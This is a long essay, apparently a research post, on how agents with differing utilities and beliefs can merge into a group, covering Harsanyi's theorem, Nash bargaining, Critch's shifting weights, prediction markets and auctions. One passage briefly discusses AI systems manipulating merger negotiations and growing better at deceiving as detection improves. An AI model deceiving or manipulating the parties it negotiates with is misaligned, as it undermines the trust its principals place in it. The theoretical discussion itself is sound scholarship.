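where *w* is Alice's weight and *v* is Bob's. If Alice's weight is larger, the group does best by giving her the whole cake. If Bob's is larger, he gets it all. If the weights are equal, every division is as good as every other.

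Ngo finds all of these unsatisfactory. Neither Alice nor Bob would want to join a group that gives the other everything. A group with equal weights might cut the cake in half, but it would give Alice the whole cake if someone offered it one extra crumb to do so. Ngo thinks this happens because nothing protects Alice's and Bob's separate interests after they merge. They might like their group to value fairness between them, but a weighted sum of their utilities can't include any further value.

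The extreme divisions depend on the linear utilities. If each person's utility were the square root of their share, extra cake would matter less to someone who already had plenty, and a group with equal weights would cut the cake in half. If Alice had twice Bob's weight, she would get four-fifths of it. For most people and most things, utility is probably closer to this than to linear, so many groups that maximize a weighted sum would divide things more evenly than Ngo's example suggests.

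### Where the weights come from

The group needs weights, but Alice's and Bob's preferences don't determine them. Suppose each assigns the whole cake a utility of 1, and Alice has a weight of 1 and Bob a weight of 2. Giving the cake to Alice is then worth 1 to the group and giving it to Bob is worth 2, so Bob gets it. If we multiply all of Alice's utilities by ten, they still represent the same preferences, because she ranks every outcome and every gamble as she did before. But giving her the cake is now worth 10 to the group, so she gets it instead of Bob.

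The group could undo this by dividing Alice's weight by ten, but to know the right weight on either scale, it would have to decide how much a cake for Alice matters compared with a cake for Bob. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof, the weights of 0.4 and 0.6 are the group's utilities for giving one person a banana and the other a coconut. An observer who knows what a group prefers can work out its weights this way, but people founding a group can't, because it doesn't have any preferences yet.

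In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) points out that a weight combines a decision about how much a person should count with a choice of units for measuring that person's utility. A bad choice of units can be disastrous. In his example, Cookie Monster gets "a bazillion" utility from every cookie, so a group that maximises total utility spends almost everything it has on cookies for him.

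Assuming that everyone counts equally settles only the first decision. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* explains that the original theorem allows some people to count for more than others, and that equality is easy to add as a premise. Harsanyi thought this premise was unnecessary because he held that an impartial person's preferences would already follow the average of everyone's utilities. But to average Alice's utilities with Bob's, that person still has to know how Alice's units compare with Bob's.

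A simple solution is to scale each member's utilities from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, but the result then depends on which outcomes the group considers possible. Suppose Alice's best outcome is a cake, and then she learns she might win a house, which she values at fifty cakes. Her utility for a cake falls from 1 to 0.02. If Bob's best outcome is still a cake, he will now win every dispute with her over one, only because she might win a house.

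Economists and philosophers have also argued about what the utilities measure. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), Sen criticised Harsanyi's theorem as hardly relevant to social ethics. Its utilities represent preferences between gambles, and a further argument is needed to show that they measure how well off people are. This objection is much less damaging if the theorem is about group agency, because a group's goal can depend on what its members prefer whether or not getting it makes them better off.

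The theorem is also limited to a single set of preferences. It doesn't require the weights to stay the same when Alice changes her mind about cake, so a group could satisfy it at every moment while its weights changed. Mongin proved a related result for rules that must handle many possible sets of preferences, which is closer to what we would need to build groups out of arbitrary members.

### Tossing a coin for the cake

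If nobody can cut the cake, the group can give it to Alice, give it to Bob, or toss a fair coin. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued against Harsanyi that a society can reasonably prefer the toss, because it gives both people a fair chance.

No weighted sum of their utilities can produce this preference, because the toss is worth the average of the two awards, and an average can't be higher than both of the numbers that go into it. The independence axiom, which covers indifference as well as preference, also rules it out. Suppose the group is indifferent between the two awards. Mixing the other award at even odds with "Bob gets the cake" gives the fair toss, while mixing "Bob gets the cake" with itself gives Bob the cake for certain. By independence, the group must also be indifferent between the toss and giving Bob the cake for certain.

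A group can prefer the toss if it multiplies its members' expected utilities instead of adding them. Suppose the cake is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other person. If the group gives it to Alice, the product is 1 × 0 = 0, and the same is true for Bob. With a toss, each expects ½, so the product is ½ × ½ = ¼. The group has to calculate each person's expected utility before multiplying. If it multiplied the final utilities and then took the average, the toss would also be worth 0, since one person always ends up with nothing.

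The product rule satisfies the Pareto condition, because anything that raises everyone's expected utility also raises the product. The members can still be expected utility maximisers. The rule violates only one premise of Harsanyi's theorem, that the group also maximises expected utility.

Scott Garrabrant has argued in detail for rules like this. In *Geometric Rationality* (2022), he groups the product rule with other methods that maximise a geometric average, such as Kelly betting, in which a gambler bets the share of her money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, he rejects the independence axiom. His agents can have a probability distribution over several utility functions, and they sometimes strictly prefer a lottery to every certain outcome. Alice and Bob's group would be such an agent, with a probability of ½ on each person's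 utility function.

An expected utility maximiser is the special case in which one utility function has a probability of 1. If we use Garrabrant's broader definition for everyone, groups and individuals are again the same type of object. The definition also works for groups of groups. If a federation puts a probability of ½ on the pair, and the pair puts ½ on Alice, then the federation puts ¼ on Alice, and the geometric average is the same whether or not we calculate the pair's value first. So the sum has no real advantage over the product on either the same-type or the composition requirement.

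Ngo summarises Garrabrant as arguing that rational agents should be able to lock in values such as fairness because of an earlier agreement, or even a hypothetical one. Suppose Alice and Bob agreed to share their luck equally before they knew there would be only one cake. Their agreement gives the group a reason to toss a coin for the cake, and that reason doesn't depend on which of them it would be better to give it to.

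### Tossing it again

The best argument for independence is that a group that violates it may keep tossing the coin instead of handing over the cake. Suppose the coin comes up in Alice's favour. Giving her the cake now has a product of 0, while tossing again has a product of ¼. If the group applies the product rule afresh, it will toss again, and it will do the same after every toss. If each toss uses up a crumb, the group will eventually have no cake left.

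The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that the problem is general. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, a recent essay against the axiom, he showed that an agent must obey independence if it always carries out its plans and, at each stage, considers only what can still happen. The essay accepts the proof but rejects the requirement to consider only what can still happen. An agent can instead follow what Edward McClennen called resolute choice, which means choosing the best overall plan at the start and carrying it out without reconsidering. A resolute group tosses the coin once and gives the cake to the winner. This violates the requirement, but that seems reasonable here because Bob has already had his even chance, and another would be unfair to Alice.

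The essay also defends individuals who violate the axiom. In a famous example, most people prefer a certain €1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of €1 million, a 10 per cent chance of €5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of €5 million to an 11 per cent chance of €1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 per cent chance of €1 million taken out of both, so by independence anyone who chooses the certain million should also choose the 11 per cent chance. The essay argues that the usual choices are reasonable, because only in the first pair does taking the gamble mean giving up a certainty. Diamond's case doesn't depend on this argument. A toss gives Bob a chance he wouldn't have if the group just gave Alice the cake, and he has an obvious reason to care about that chance.

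A weighted sum counts the half-chance that the toss gives Bob, but it also counts the half-chance that the toss takes from Alice, and with equal weights the two cancel out. To prefer the toss, the group has to think that a chance matters more when it goes to someone who has none. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on what goals to give a powerful AI, rejects any extra term for equality because our intuitions about sharing out good things may be poor guides to sharing out utility. This argument has some merit. A second slice of cake usually does less good than a first, which is a reason to share cake equally, but people's utility functions already account for that difference.

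Defenders of the sum can also say that if Alice and Bob value fair procedures, their utilities should include this. If each gets an extra 0.1 when a toss decides who gets the cake, the toss has a total of 1.2, compared with 1 for an outright award, so the group can prefer the toss and still obey every axiom. If neither values fairness, a group that prefers the toss has a value that none of its members has. This is a good reply for groups whose members care about fairness, but it doesn't help with Alice and Bob as Ngo describes them, since they care only about cake and still won't join a group that may give them none.

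### Bargaining over the weights

For Alice and Bob, the product rule is an example of the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Each side has a fallback, which is the utility it gets if they reach no agreement. The solution is the outcome or gamble with the highest value of

(*A* − *f*) × (*B* − *g*),

where *A* and *B* are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities and *f* and *g* are their fallbacks. Multiplying Alice's utilities by ten multiplies every one of these products by ten, so it doesn't change which is highest. The group therefore never has to compare her units with his.

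The solution does require the fallbacks. If the cake can be cut and both fallbacks are 0, Alice and Bob get half each. If Alice could get a fifth of a cake elsewhere, the product is (*x* − 0.2)(1 − *x*), where *x* is her share, and it is highest at 0.6. The solution thus replaces a dispute about units with one about what each side could do alone. It can also reward someone for making the other side's fallback worse.

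Garrabrant found a connection between this solution and the weighted sum. Suppose the cake can be cut and both fallbacks are 0, but Bob's utility is now the square root of his share. The product is highest when Alice gets two-thirds of the cake, which gives her a utility of about 0.67 and Bob about 0.58. If we multiply Alice's utilities by 1.5 and Bob's by about 1.73, each of them gets exactly 1. On these new scales, the same division maximizes both the total utility and the utility of whoever is worse off. Garrabrant proved that such scales exist whenever the group can use gambles and can make everyone better off than their fallback.

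So bargaining can supply the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. Alice and Bob could bargain first and then set up a group that maximises the sum of their utilities with weights of 1.5 and 1.73. But these weights suit only the options and fallbacks they had in mind. If they later have to divide something else, bargaining again may lead to different weights. A group that bargains over every decision separately may therefore not maximise any single utility function.

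### Replies to the cake example

One commenter on Ngo's post thought he had misjudged what linear agents want, because Alice should gladly accept a deal that gives her slightly more than twice as much cake half the time and nothing otherwise. Suppose she and Bob have £100 to spend on cakes. Each cake costs £8 to supply to one of them and £10 to the other, and Alice and Bob are equally likely to be the cheaper one to supply. If they split the money, one gets 6.25 cakes and the other gets 5, so each expects 5.625. A group with equal weights would spend it all on the person who is cheaper to supply. That person gets 12.5 cakes, so each expects 6.25. The group's indifference about who gets the cake, which Ngo saw as a weakness, makes both of them better off on average.

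A second commenter argued that any sensible merger produces a weighted sum. Alice and Bob shouldn't accept a merger if another would be better for both, so they should choose a point on the Pareto frontier, where neither can gain unless the other loses. If we plot every available pair of expected utilities on a graph, the points form a shape with no dents, because Alice and Bob can use gambles. A straight line can therefore touch the shape at the chosen point without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives the weights, and no available point has a higher weighted sum than the chosen one.

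With one indivisible cake and linear utilities, the frontier is a straight line from "all for Alice" to "all for Bob". Equal weights make every point on it equally good, so they don't single out the even chance that Alice and Bob agreed on. The commenter's solution was to merge into an agent that first tosses a coin and from then on aims at the winner's end of the line. Another reader asked why they shouldn't merge into an agent with equal weights. The answer was that Alice isn't indifferent between all the cake and none. She bargained for an even chance, and an indifferent agent might not give her one.

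Ngo objects that Harsanyi's theorem gives the group one weighted sum, so it strictly doesn't allow a coin toss between two such sums. Whether this is a problem depends on when the group forms. In the commenter's version, Alice and Bob are already a group when they toss the coin, and if the group prefers tossing to either award, it violates independence. They could avoid this by tossing the coin before they merge, because Alice, Bob and the agent they become can then all be expected utility maximisers. But that would rarely help a company, which usually exists long before its members face any given dispute. Tossing a coin once and for all would also leave the company pursuing one department head's wishes indefinitely.

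### Honesty and broken agreements

Ngo agreed with the first commenter about ideal bargainers but said that the deal fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. It rewards lying about the cost of supplying each person, and it gives Bob a strong reason to back out once he realises he will get no more cake. Outsiders could also interfere. For example, a friend of Alice's might sell the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, so that Bob's money went towards feeding her.

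These complaints concern enforcement. Whether a rational group can prefer a coin toss and how to compare Alice's utilities with Bob's are separate questions, which would remain even if Alice and Bob were perfectly honest and always kept their word. Ngo thinks expected utility theorists dismiss enforcement problems as messy details, when these problems are hints that the theory is missing something.

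Ngo answered the second commenter with the example of a marriage. A couple who make some decisions separately will sometimes act inconsistently, which puts them below the Pareto frontier. They could reach it if one of them became a dictator who took full account of the other's wishes. But the dictator would have no reason to keep doing so, and the other partner knows this. Both would rather keep some power and accept some waste, as countries do when they choose democracy. He therefore looks for procedures that members have an incentive to follow honestly, even if an ideal merger would be more efficient.

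Another commenter suggested a way for one AI system to prove to another what program it runs. The two would jointly supervise the construction of a replacement for the first system and check that it ran the stated program. The first system would then give the replacement all its resources and shut down. Ngo replied that this solves the problem only if the program contains an explicit utility function, which could then be merged with the second system's, and not if the goals are hidden in a neural network. The scheme could also encourage manipulation. Alice could claim that she gets very angry without cake, and then change herself to make it true before the merger. The commenter thought that negotiators might discover her original goals from her history. Ngo doubted that they could rely on this, because as agents get better at detecting deception, the agents they deal with will also get better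 at deceiving.

Enforcement is a problem for the product rule as well as the sum. If Bob loses the toss, he has the same reason to keep the cake whichever rule the group was following. The product rule does remove one incentive to lie, since Alice gains nothing by claiming that every cake is worth ten times as much to her. But she can still gain by lying about her fallback. In the earlier example with two linear agents, if she convinces Bob that she could get a fifth of a cake elsewhere, she gets 0.6 of their cake instead of half.

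## Groups whose members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem requires the members to agree about the probabilities, and the bicycle company's heads of sales and finance don't. The group can average its members' utilities to get its aims and their probabilities to get its beliefs. It can then maximise expected utility as an individual would, but it may refuse to do something that every member wants.

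### A duel that both sides want

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can still back down. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each man, losing −2 and calling off the duel 0. Each man thinks he has a 0.9 chance of winning, so he expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 and wants to fight.

The two men can't both be right about their chances of winning. If the first man's real chance is *p*, his expected utility is *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2, and his opponent's is 1 − 3*p*. These add up to −1 whatever *p* is, so a group with one shared belief and equal weights refuses the duel. If the group averages the two men's beliefs, its estimate of *p* is 0.5 and each man's expected utility is −0.5, so it refuses even if it gives one man more weight than the other.

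Howard Raiffa described a similar case in 1968, in which every expert on a panel prefers one option, but another has the higher expected utility when their utilities and probabilities are each averaged. He thought the averages gave the right answer.

### The impossibility results

Other ways of combining beliefs and aims run into the same problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, looked for a procedure that meets three conditions:

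- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values depend only on their values.
- If the members all have the same beliefs, the group has them too.
- The group's choices are always Pareto optimal, so no alternative is better for one member and worse for none, by the members' own estimates.

They proved that any such procedure must take the group's beliefs from a single member. Adopting one duellist's beliefs still isn't enough to make their group fight. Under the first man's beliefs, the duel has an expected value of 0.7 for him and −1.7 for his opponent, so the total is still −1. The group will fight only if it also gives the first man's wishes more than about 71 per cent of the weight.

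Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, obtained related results without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately. He assumed that the members and the group all satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms, under which an agent maximises expected utility using its own probabilities. He also assumed affine independence, which roughly means that no member's probabilities, or no member's utilities, are a weighted combination of the others'. Under weak versions of the Pareto condition, only dictatorial rules are possible. Under the strong version, which also covers options that are better for one member and worse for none, no rule works unless the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities. Without affine independence, other rules sometimes work.

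The heads of sales and finance are an exception because they have identical utilities. If they average their probabilities, the pair will never reject something they both want.

The duel shows why such cases are exceptional. The simplest way to respect the duellists' agreement is to add the utility each man expects by his own beliefs, which gives 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. But this total multiplies the first man's utility by 0.9 if he wins and by only 0.1 if he loses. The same holds for his opponent, so the sum gives less weight to whichever man is killed. The group's concern for each man therefore depends on who wins, and no single utility function combined with a single set of probabilities can represent this.

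In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin considered letting the group's utility function vary with the state of the world. Economists have other reasons to allow this, since the value of money to someone may depend on whether he is alive. The impossibility disappears if utility can vary without restriction, but then the group's beliefs can't be inferred from its choices. In the duel, each possible winner contributes 0.7 to the total, which could be a probability of 0.5 times a utility of 1.4 or a probability of 0.7 times a utility of 1. Mongin also tried a more restrictive theory that determines the probabilities, but similar impossibility results hold there under stronger technical assumptions.

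### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Another response is to deny that the group should follow its members in such cases. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that unanimity is "spurious" when people share a preference but not their reasons for it.

Suppose the bicycle company hires a new head of engineering, who would enjoy a small scooter project but dreads a large one. She values entry at −12 if demand is strong and 8 if it is weak, and she puts the probability of strong demand at only 0.2. She therefore expects 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 12 = 4 from entry, while the head of sales still expects 6. Both vote for scooters, he because he expects them to sell and she because she expects them not to. If they agreed on the probability of strong demand, whatever it was, their expected utilities would add up to −2.

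Mongin argues that anyone who ranks options on a group's behalf needs reasons, and that these can come only from the members' preferences and their reasons for them. If the members' reasons conflict, a unanimous preference isn't enough. He distinguishes this from the democratic principle that a government should carry out what its citizens unanimously decide. Similarly, the company could have a duty to build scooters because both department heads voted for them, without itself preferring to build them. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

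### Respecting only some agreements

Gilboa and colleagues propose a weaker Pareto condition that applies only when the members agree on the probabilities of both options' outcomes. If all the members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too. They prove that a group of expected utility maximisers meets this condition exactly when the group's utility function and probabilities are each a linear combination of its members'.

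Surprisingly, a condition about cases where members agree determines what the group believes when they disagree. The proof starts with an event that every member considers 50 per cent likely. Every member is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if the event doesn't happen, so the group must be indifferent too, and must therefore give the event a probability of 50 per cent. The proof then extends this to other events by showing that the group's probability for an event is a linear function of the members' probabilities.

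Taking a weighted average of members' probabilities works well for the belief requirement. If a company gives its department heads equal weight and they put the probability of strong demand at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, the company's probability is 0.6. The heads of sales and finance can still disagree with that figure and with each other. The company can also weight beliefs differently from wishes, for example by giving extra weight to the head of sales's beliefs about demand but not to what he wants.

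The drawback is that the group will sometimes overrule all its members, as it does with the duellists. People who foresee this may not want to join. Some weights could also be negative, and one member could be a dictator, as in the weakest version of Harsanyi's theorem.

Even the weaker condition can give bad results when members have different information. Suppose three horses race. Alice knows that horse 1 lost, Bob knows that horse 2 lost, and each thinks the two remaining horses are equally likely to have won. Both are then indifferent between a bet on horse 3 and a bet that horse 1 or horse 2 won, so the condition requires the group to be indifferent too. But if Alice and Bob pooled what they know, they would be certain that horse 3 won. Mongin and Pivato call this problem complementary ignorance. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses a horse-race example in which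 a geometric average of the beliefs gives the right answer. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that anyone who knows enough about the members' beliefs to apply the weaker condition also knows enough to pool this kind of private information.

A group that takes ordinary averages of its members' beliefs can also fail to update correctly on new evidence. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, assumes a minimal Pareto condition and continuity, and shows that a group can follow expected utility and update its beliefs correctly, but only if it combines its members' values linearly and their beliefs geometrically.

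A group could also have more than one set of probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses a condition that requires a group to respect unanimity when its members have the same tastes about the relevant outcomes. Under this condition, each of the group's possible beliefs is a weighted average of beliefs that its members find plausible. A further condition requires the group to include every combination of those beliefs, which stops it from ignoring one member's doubts.

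### Critch's shifting weights

Andrew Critch considers what the members would choose if they designed the group themselves. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Critch imagines two players who build a machine to act for both of them. In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Critch and Russell note that the machine could equally be a corporation or anything else that follows a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible series of observations. They look for policies that are Pareto optimal when each player judges by their own beliefs.

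Critch proved that a policy is Pareto optimal in this sense exactly when there are starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ such that it always chooses the action with the highest value of

*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂.

Here *P*₁ is the probability, under the first player's original beliefs, of everything the machine has observed so far, given its actions. *E*₁ is the utility the first player now expects from the action. *P*₂ and *E*₂ are the corresponding quantities for the second player.

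Suppose the players start with weights of 0.5 each, and the machine observes something they had given probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying each player's weight by their probability gives 0.4 and 0.1. Only the ratio matters, so we can rescale the weights to 0.8 and 0.2. If the players gave the next observation probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, the weights become about 0.57 and 0.43, so a player can regain lost influence. When the players have the same beliefs, the ratio never changes, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weights.

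In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice all of a red cake and Bob all of a green one, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from sharing it equally. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't achieve this. With equal weights, for example, it always shares the cake, and if one person has more than two-thirds of the weight, it always gives that person the whole cake.

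This bet has the same structure as the duel. Compared with sharing the cake, the winner of the bet gains 10 and the loser loses 20. Dividing by ten gives the duellists' 1 and −2, and the probabilities are the same. So if the duellists designed a group by Critch's method and gave themselves equal weights, the group would go ahead with the duel.

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) would not count the cake bet as an improvement on sharing. They accept trade based on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, but think that trade based on incompatible beliefs may show that somebody is mistaken. So they also require that there be a single belief under which everyone would gain from the trade. No belief meets that requirement here, because Alice gains from the bet only if the probability of red is above two-thirds, and Bob gains only if it is below one-third.

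Their requirement makes sense for an outside adviser, but it is harder to impose on Alice and Bob, who would each have to give up a bet they think is good. A better reason for them to hesitate is that each person's confidence may be evidence for the other. Critch assumes that the players already know each other's beliefs and don't want to revise their own. He admits that this is unrealistic if, for example, Bob has seen things that Alice hasn't. She might then offer him some of her weight in return for his information, but Critch leaves finding a good procedure for this to future work.

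### Whether the composite still has a goal

Critch's proof suggests that a machine can have a goal of its own even if it favours Alice after one observation and Bob after another. Suppose someone secretly tosses a coin that lands heads with probability *w*₁. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and her utility function is correct; if it lands tails, Bob's beliefs and utility function are correct instead. A machine that maximises expected utility in this situation will treat each observation as evidence about the coin. The weights it gives to Alice and Bob change because they are its updated probabilities of heads and tails, but its utility function stays the same.

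The coin is a fiction, as Critch says, because the colour of a cake can't show whose wishes are correct. But the machine behaves much like someone holding the stakes for a bet. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The person holding the money doesn't change goals on learning the year, because the goal was always to pay the winner.

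There is a good case, then, that the composite has a goal, but the goal belongs to the whole policy. An observer who arrives after the weights have shifted will see a machine that gives Alice more weight and won't know why. She needs the starting weights, the players' original beliefs and the record of observations to predict what it will do next. This is still better than the country that picks a random dictator at each vote, because nobody can predict that country's next goal.

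The construction also meets the same-type and composition requirements fairly well. The imaginary situation is a decision problem of the same kind as each player's own, so the composite can become a member of a larger group. Critch notes that his results extend to any number of players, combined one after another in any order.

### Members who lose influence

If the cake looks green, Alice gets nothing and would do better by insisting on half. Critch and Russell recognise this problem and suggest that openly settling bets could make contracts more attractive, provided the parties are still willing to honour them afterwards.

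The problem may grow over time. Suppose two players start with equal weights, and one gives a probability of 0.6 to each of ten successive observations while the other gives 0.5. After the ten observations, their weights are about 0.86 and 0.14. After fifty, the better forecaster has about 9,000 times the other's weight. A player who gives zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all influence, and has no reason to stay unless leaving carries a penalty.

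Evidence may also bring the players' beliefs together without restoring the loser's weight. If the head of finance now accepts that demand for scooters is strong, she could reasonably ask why an old forecasting mistake should make her wishes count for less. She accepted this risk in return for more influence if she turned out to be right. A court may accept that reason, but the company still has to work with her. A machine that nobody can reprogram would avoid the problem, though Critch and Russell note that people usually keep some control over whatever acts for them.

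### Ngo's interpretation

Ngo sees Critch's result as support for his theory of coalitions. He interprets it to mean that agents who disagree about the future should bet their influence on it, so that those who predict well become powerful. He takes this as evidence that agents who bargain over how to make decisions together, and want a procedure that rewards honesty, will by default arrive at some version of a prediction market, where traders bet on future events.

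Good forecasters gain weight in Critch's composite much as they gain money in a market. The composite also has something like a market price, which is the average of the players' probabilities using their current weights. In the earlier example with equal starting weights and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, this price is 0.5.

But Critch's theorem assumes that the players already know one another's beliefs, and Critch lists getting them to report those beliefs honestly as an unsolved problem. Players might misstate their beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions affect them, or lie about their fallbacks. The theorem also concerns only which policies are Pareto optimal, and a policy can be Pareto optimal even if it serves one player and ignores the other. So the theorem supports Ngo's idea that influence should follow successful prediction, but he needs a separate argument that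 bargaining would produce a market.

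## Groups built from markets, auctions and votes

Ngo argues that an ideal merger would require the members of a group to check one another's honesty and foresee every decision they will face, and that they usually can't do either. A company that adds up its department heads' utilities has to ask them for the numbers and hope that nobody lies. Critch's players settle in advance what to do in each case, but members who can't foresee every case can't do this. Ngo therefore expects the members to bargain over how to make decisions. The heads of the bicycle company would agree on who decides about new products and by what method, and the method would also cover products that nobody has thought of yet. Ngo calls such a group a coalitional agent.

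Bargaining theorists normally study one question at a time, such as how to divide a cake. Ngo thinks that solutions like Nash's should in principle also work for choosing a procedure, but he knows of little research on this.

### Procedures that reward honesty

A procedure is incentive-compatible if each participant does best by reporting its beliefs and wishes truthfully. Ngo's example is "I cut, you choose", in which Alice cuts a cake in two and Bob takes the piece he prefers. If she cuts it unevenly, he may leave her the worse piece, so she makes two pieces that she values equally, and neither has to trust the other.

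Even this procedure doesn't always reward honesty. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla. Alice likes both equally, and Bob likes only chocolate. If Alice knows this, she can put 51 per cent of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob will take the first piece, and Alice will get about three-quarters of the cake. An even cut is safest for Alice because it guarantees her half whatever Bob likes, but it is her best choice only if she knows little about his tastes.

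Ngo lists several other simple procedures. Each member could control one type of decision, or the group could pick a member at random to make each decision. It could also vote between two options, or let one member choose which of the others will decide. Some of these procedures give members no reason to misstate their preferences when the group faces a single decision. In a majority vote between two options, for example, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. But if the company votes on scooters today and on hiring tomorrow, the department heads can trade votes, and their ballots no longer reflect what they want.

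A commenter on Ngo's post objected that incentive compatibility can't distinguish coalitional agents from other groups, because every procedure has an honest equivalent. Economists call this the revelation principle. If the department heads lie to one another in predictable ways, they could instead report the truth to a program that works out the lies they would have told and carries out the decision that would have followed. Nobody would gain by lying to the program, since it already computes the lie that would serve each of them best. The commenter is right about this, but the honest version leads the company to the same decisions as the lies would have. The members still need to know which decisions they can reach when anyone is free to lie, and that depends on the procedure.

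### A market for forecasts

Ngo also approaches the problem from active inference, in which an agent's goals are very rigid beliefs. He defines a subagent as a cluster of roughly consistent beliefs and goals. A subagent might cover a person's beliefs and desires about a single object if the standard of consistency is strict, or a whole ideology if it is looser. Ngo asks how such an agent would have to change if its subagents could act strategically, and answers that it would need a prediction market for facts, an auction for plans and a vote for values.

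The usual way to combine forecasts is to average them, giving more weight to the more confident ones, but forecasters can easily exploit this by misreporting their beliefs. If the head of sales puts the probability of strong demand for scooters at 0.8 and the head of finance puts it at 0.4, a simple average is 0.6. The head of finance can bring the average down to her own 0.4 by reporting 0.

In a prediction market, the heads of sales and finance would trade a contract that pays £1 if demand is strong. At a price of £0.60, the head of sales expects to gain £0.20 on each contract he buys, and the head of finance expects to gain £0.20 on each one she sells. The resulting price serves as the company's probability that demand is strong. Someone who trades against their own beliefs expects to lose money, and a trader who keeps losing money has less and less influence on the price.

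Traders also have a reason to remove inconsistencies. If contracts on strong demand cost £0.60 and contracts on weak demand cost £0.50, a trader can sell one of each for £1.10 and pay out exactly £1. Such trades continue until the two prices add up to £1. Prices can also avoid the contradiction in List and Pettit's court case. If the court gives a valid contract a probability of two-thirds, a breach two-thirds and liability one-third, the three probabilities are consistent, although rounding each to yes or no would produce a contradictory verdict.

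Ngo's model for this part is Garrabrant induction, a theory of reasoning that Scott Garrabrant and several colleagues developed. Its traders are computer programs that bet on claims, including mathematical claims that nobody has had time to check. The prices count as reasonable if no sufficiently fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

A market is easier to manipulate when its price affects what the group does. Suppose the bicycle company will sell scooters only if the price is above £0.50. Nobody can measure demand unless the company sells scooters, so if it stays out, the market has to cancel all the trades and return everyone's money. The head of engineering, who opposes scooters whatever the demand, can then sell contracts until the price falls below £0.50. The company stays out, and he gets his money back. The other heads can stop him by buying,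 but only if they have enough money. Garrabrant induction deals with traders who want to profit from their bets, so it doesn't rule out manipulation by someone who wants to change the decision.

### An auction for plans

Ngo doesn't think a group should choose its actions through a prediction market. Someone who expects a complicated plan to succeed can profit by betting on any part of it, but making the plan succeed requires coordinating every part. Selling scooters takes a design, a factory and a sales team, and it makes no sense to let three different bidders control them. So Ngo wants a procedure that gives one plan control over everything it needs.

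He borrows it from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), which covers agents with limited computing power. The paper points out that standard decision theory assumes an agent can carry out every relevant calculation. Suppose one option pays 0.6 and another pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The only guidance in the standard theory is to calculate the digit and choose accordingly, which is almost certainly impossible. If nobody can predict such digits better than by guessing, the sensible choice is 0.6.

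Oesterheld and colleagues imagine an agent that faces a long series of decisions and contains many "hypotheses". Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. For every decision, the agent holds an auction in which each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, and the winner pays its bid and receives the resulting reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. The total of these allowances per round shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time.

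Suppose two hypotheses each start with wealth of 1. The first recommends scooters and promises 0.9, but scooters earn only 0.5. The second recommends cargo bikes, promises 0.7 and earns 0.7. The first wins the opening auction, pays 0.9 and receives 0.5, which leaves it with 0.6. It can no longer outbid the second, which wins the next auction and breaks even. The first cannot win again until its allowances bring its wealth above 0.7. It then loses about 0.2 in another trial. As the allowances shrink, these trials become rarer.

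In the long run, an agent built this way doesn't overestimate its rewards on average. It can also keep rejecting a hypothesis that repeatedly predicts more reward than the agent expects only if repeated trials have shown that the actual rewards fall short of the predictions. Together, these conditions imply that if one option reliably gives at least a certain reward, and a fast enough program can identify that option and amount, the agent will eventually get at least that much on average. In the π example, an agent that repeatedly faced such choices would learn to take the 0.6.

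Ngo likes the auction because a rational bidder won't promise more than it expects to earn. A commenter replied that someone might overbid to mislead the others and benefit later. The proof limits the damage whatever the bidder's motive, because no hypothesis can spend more than it has. The bids therefore can't exceed the rewards by more than the total of the allowances and any starting wealth.

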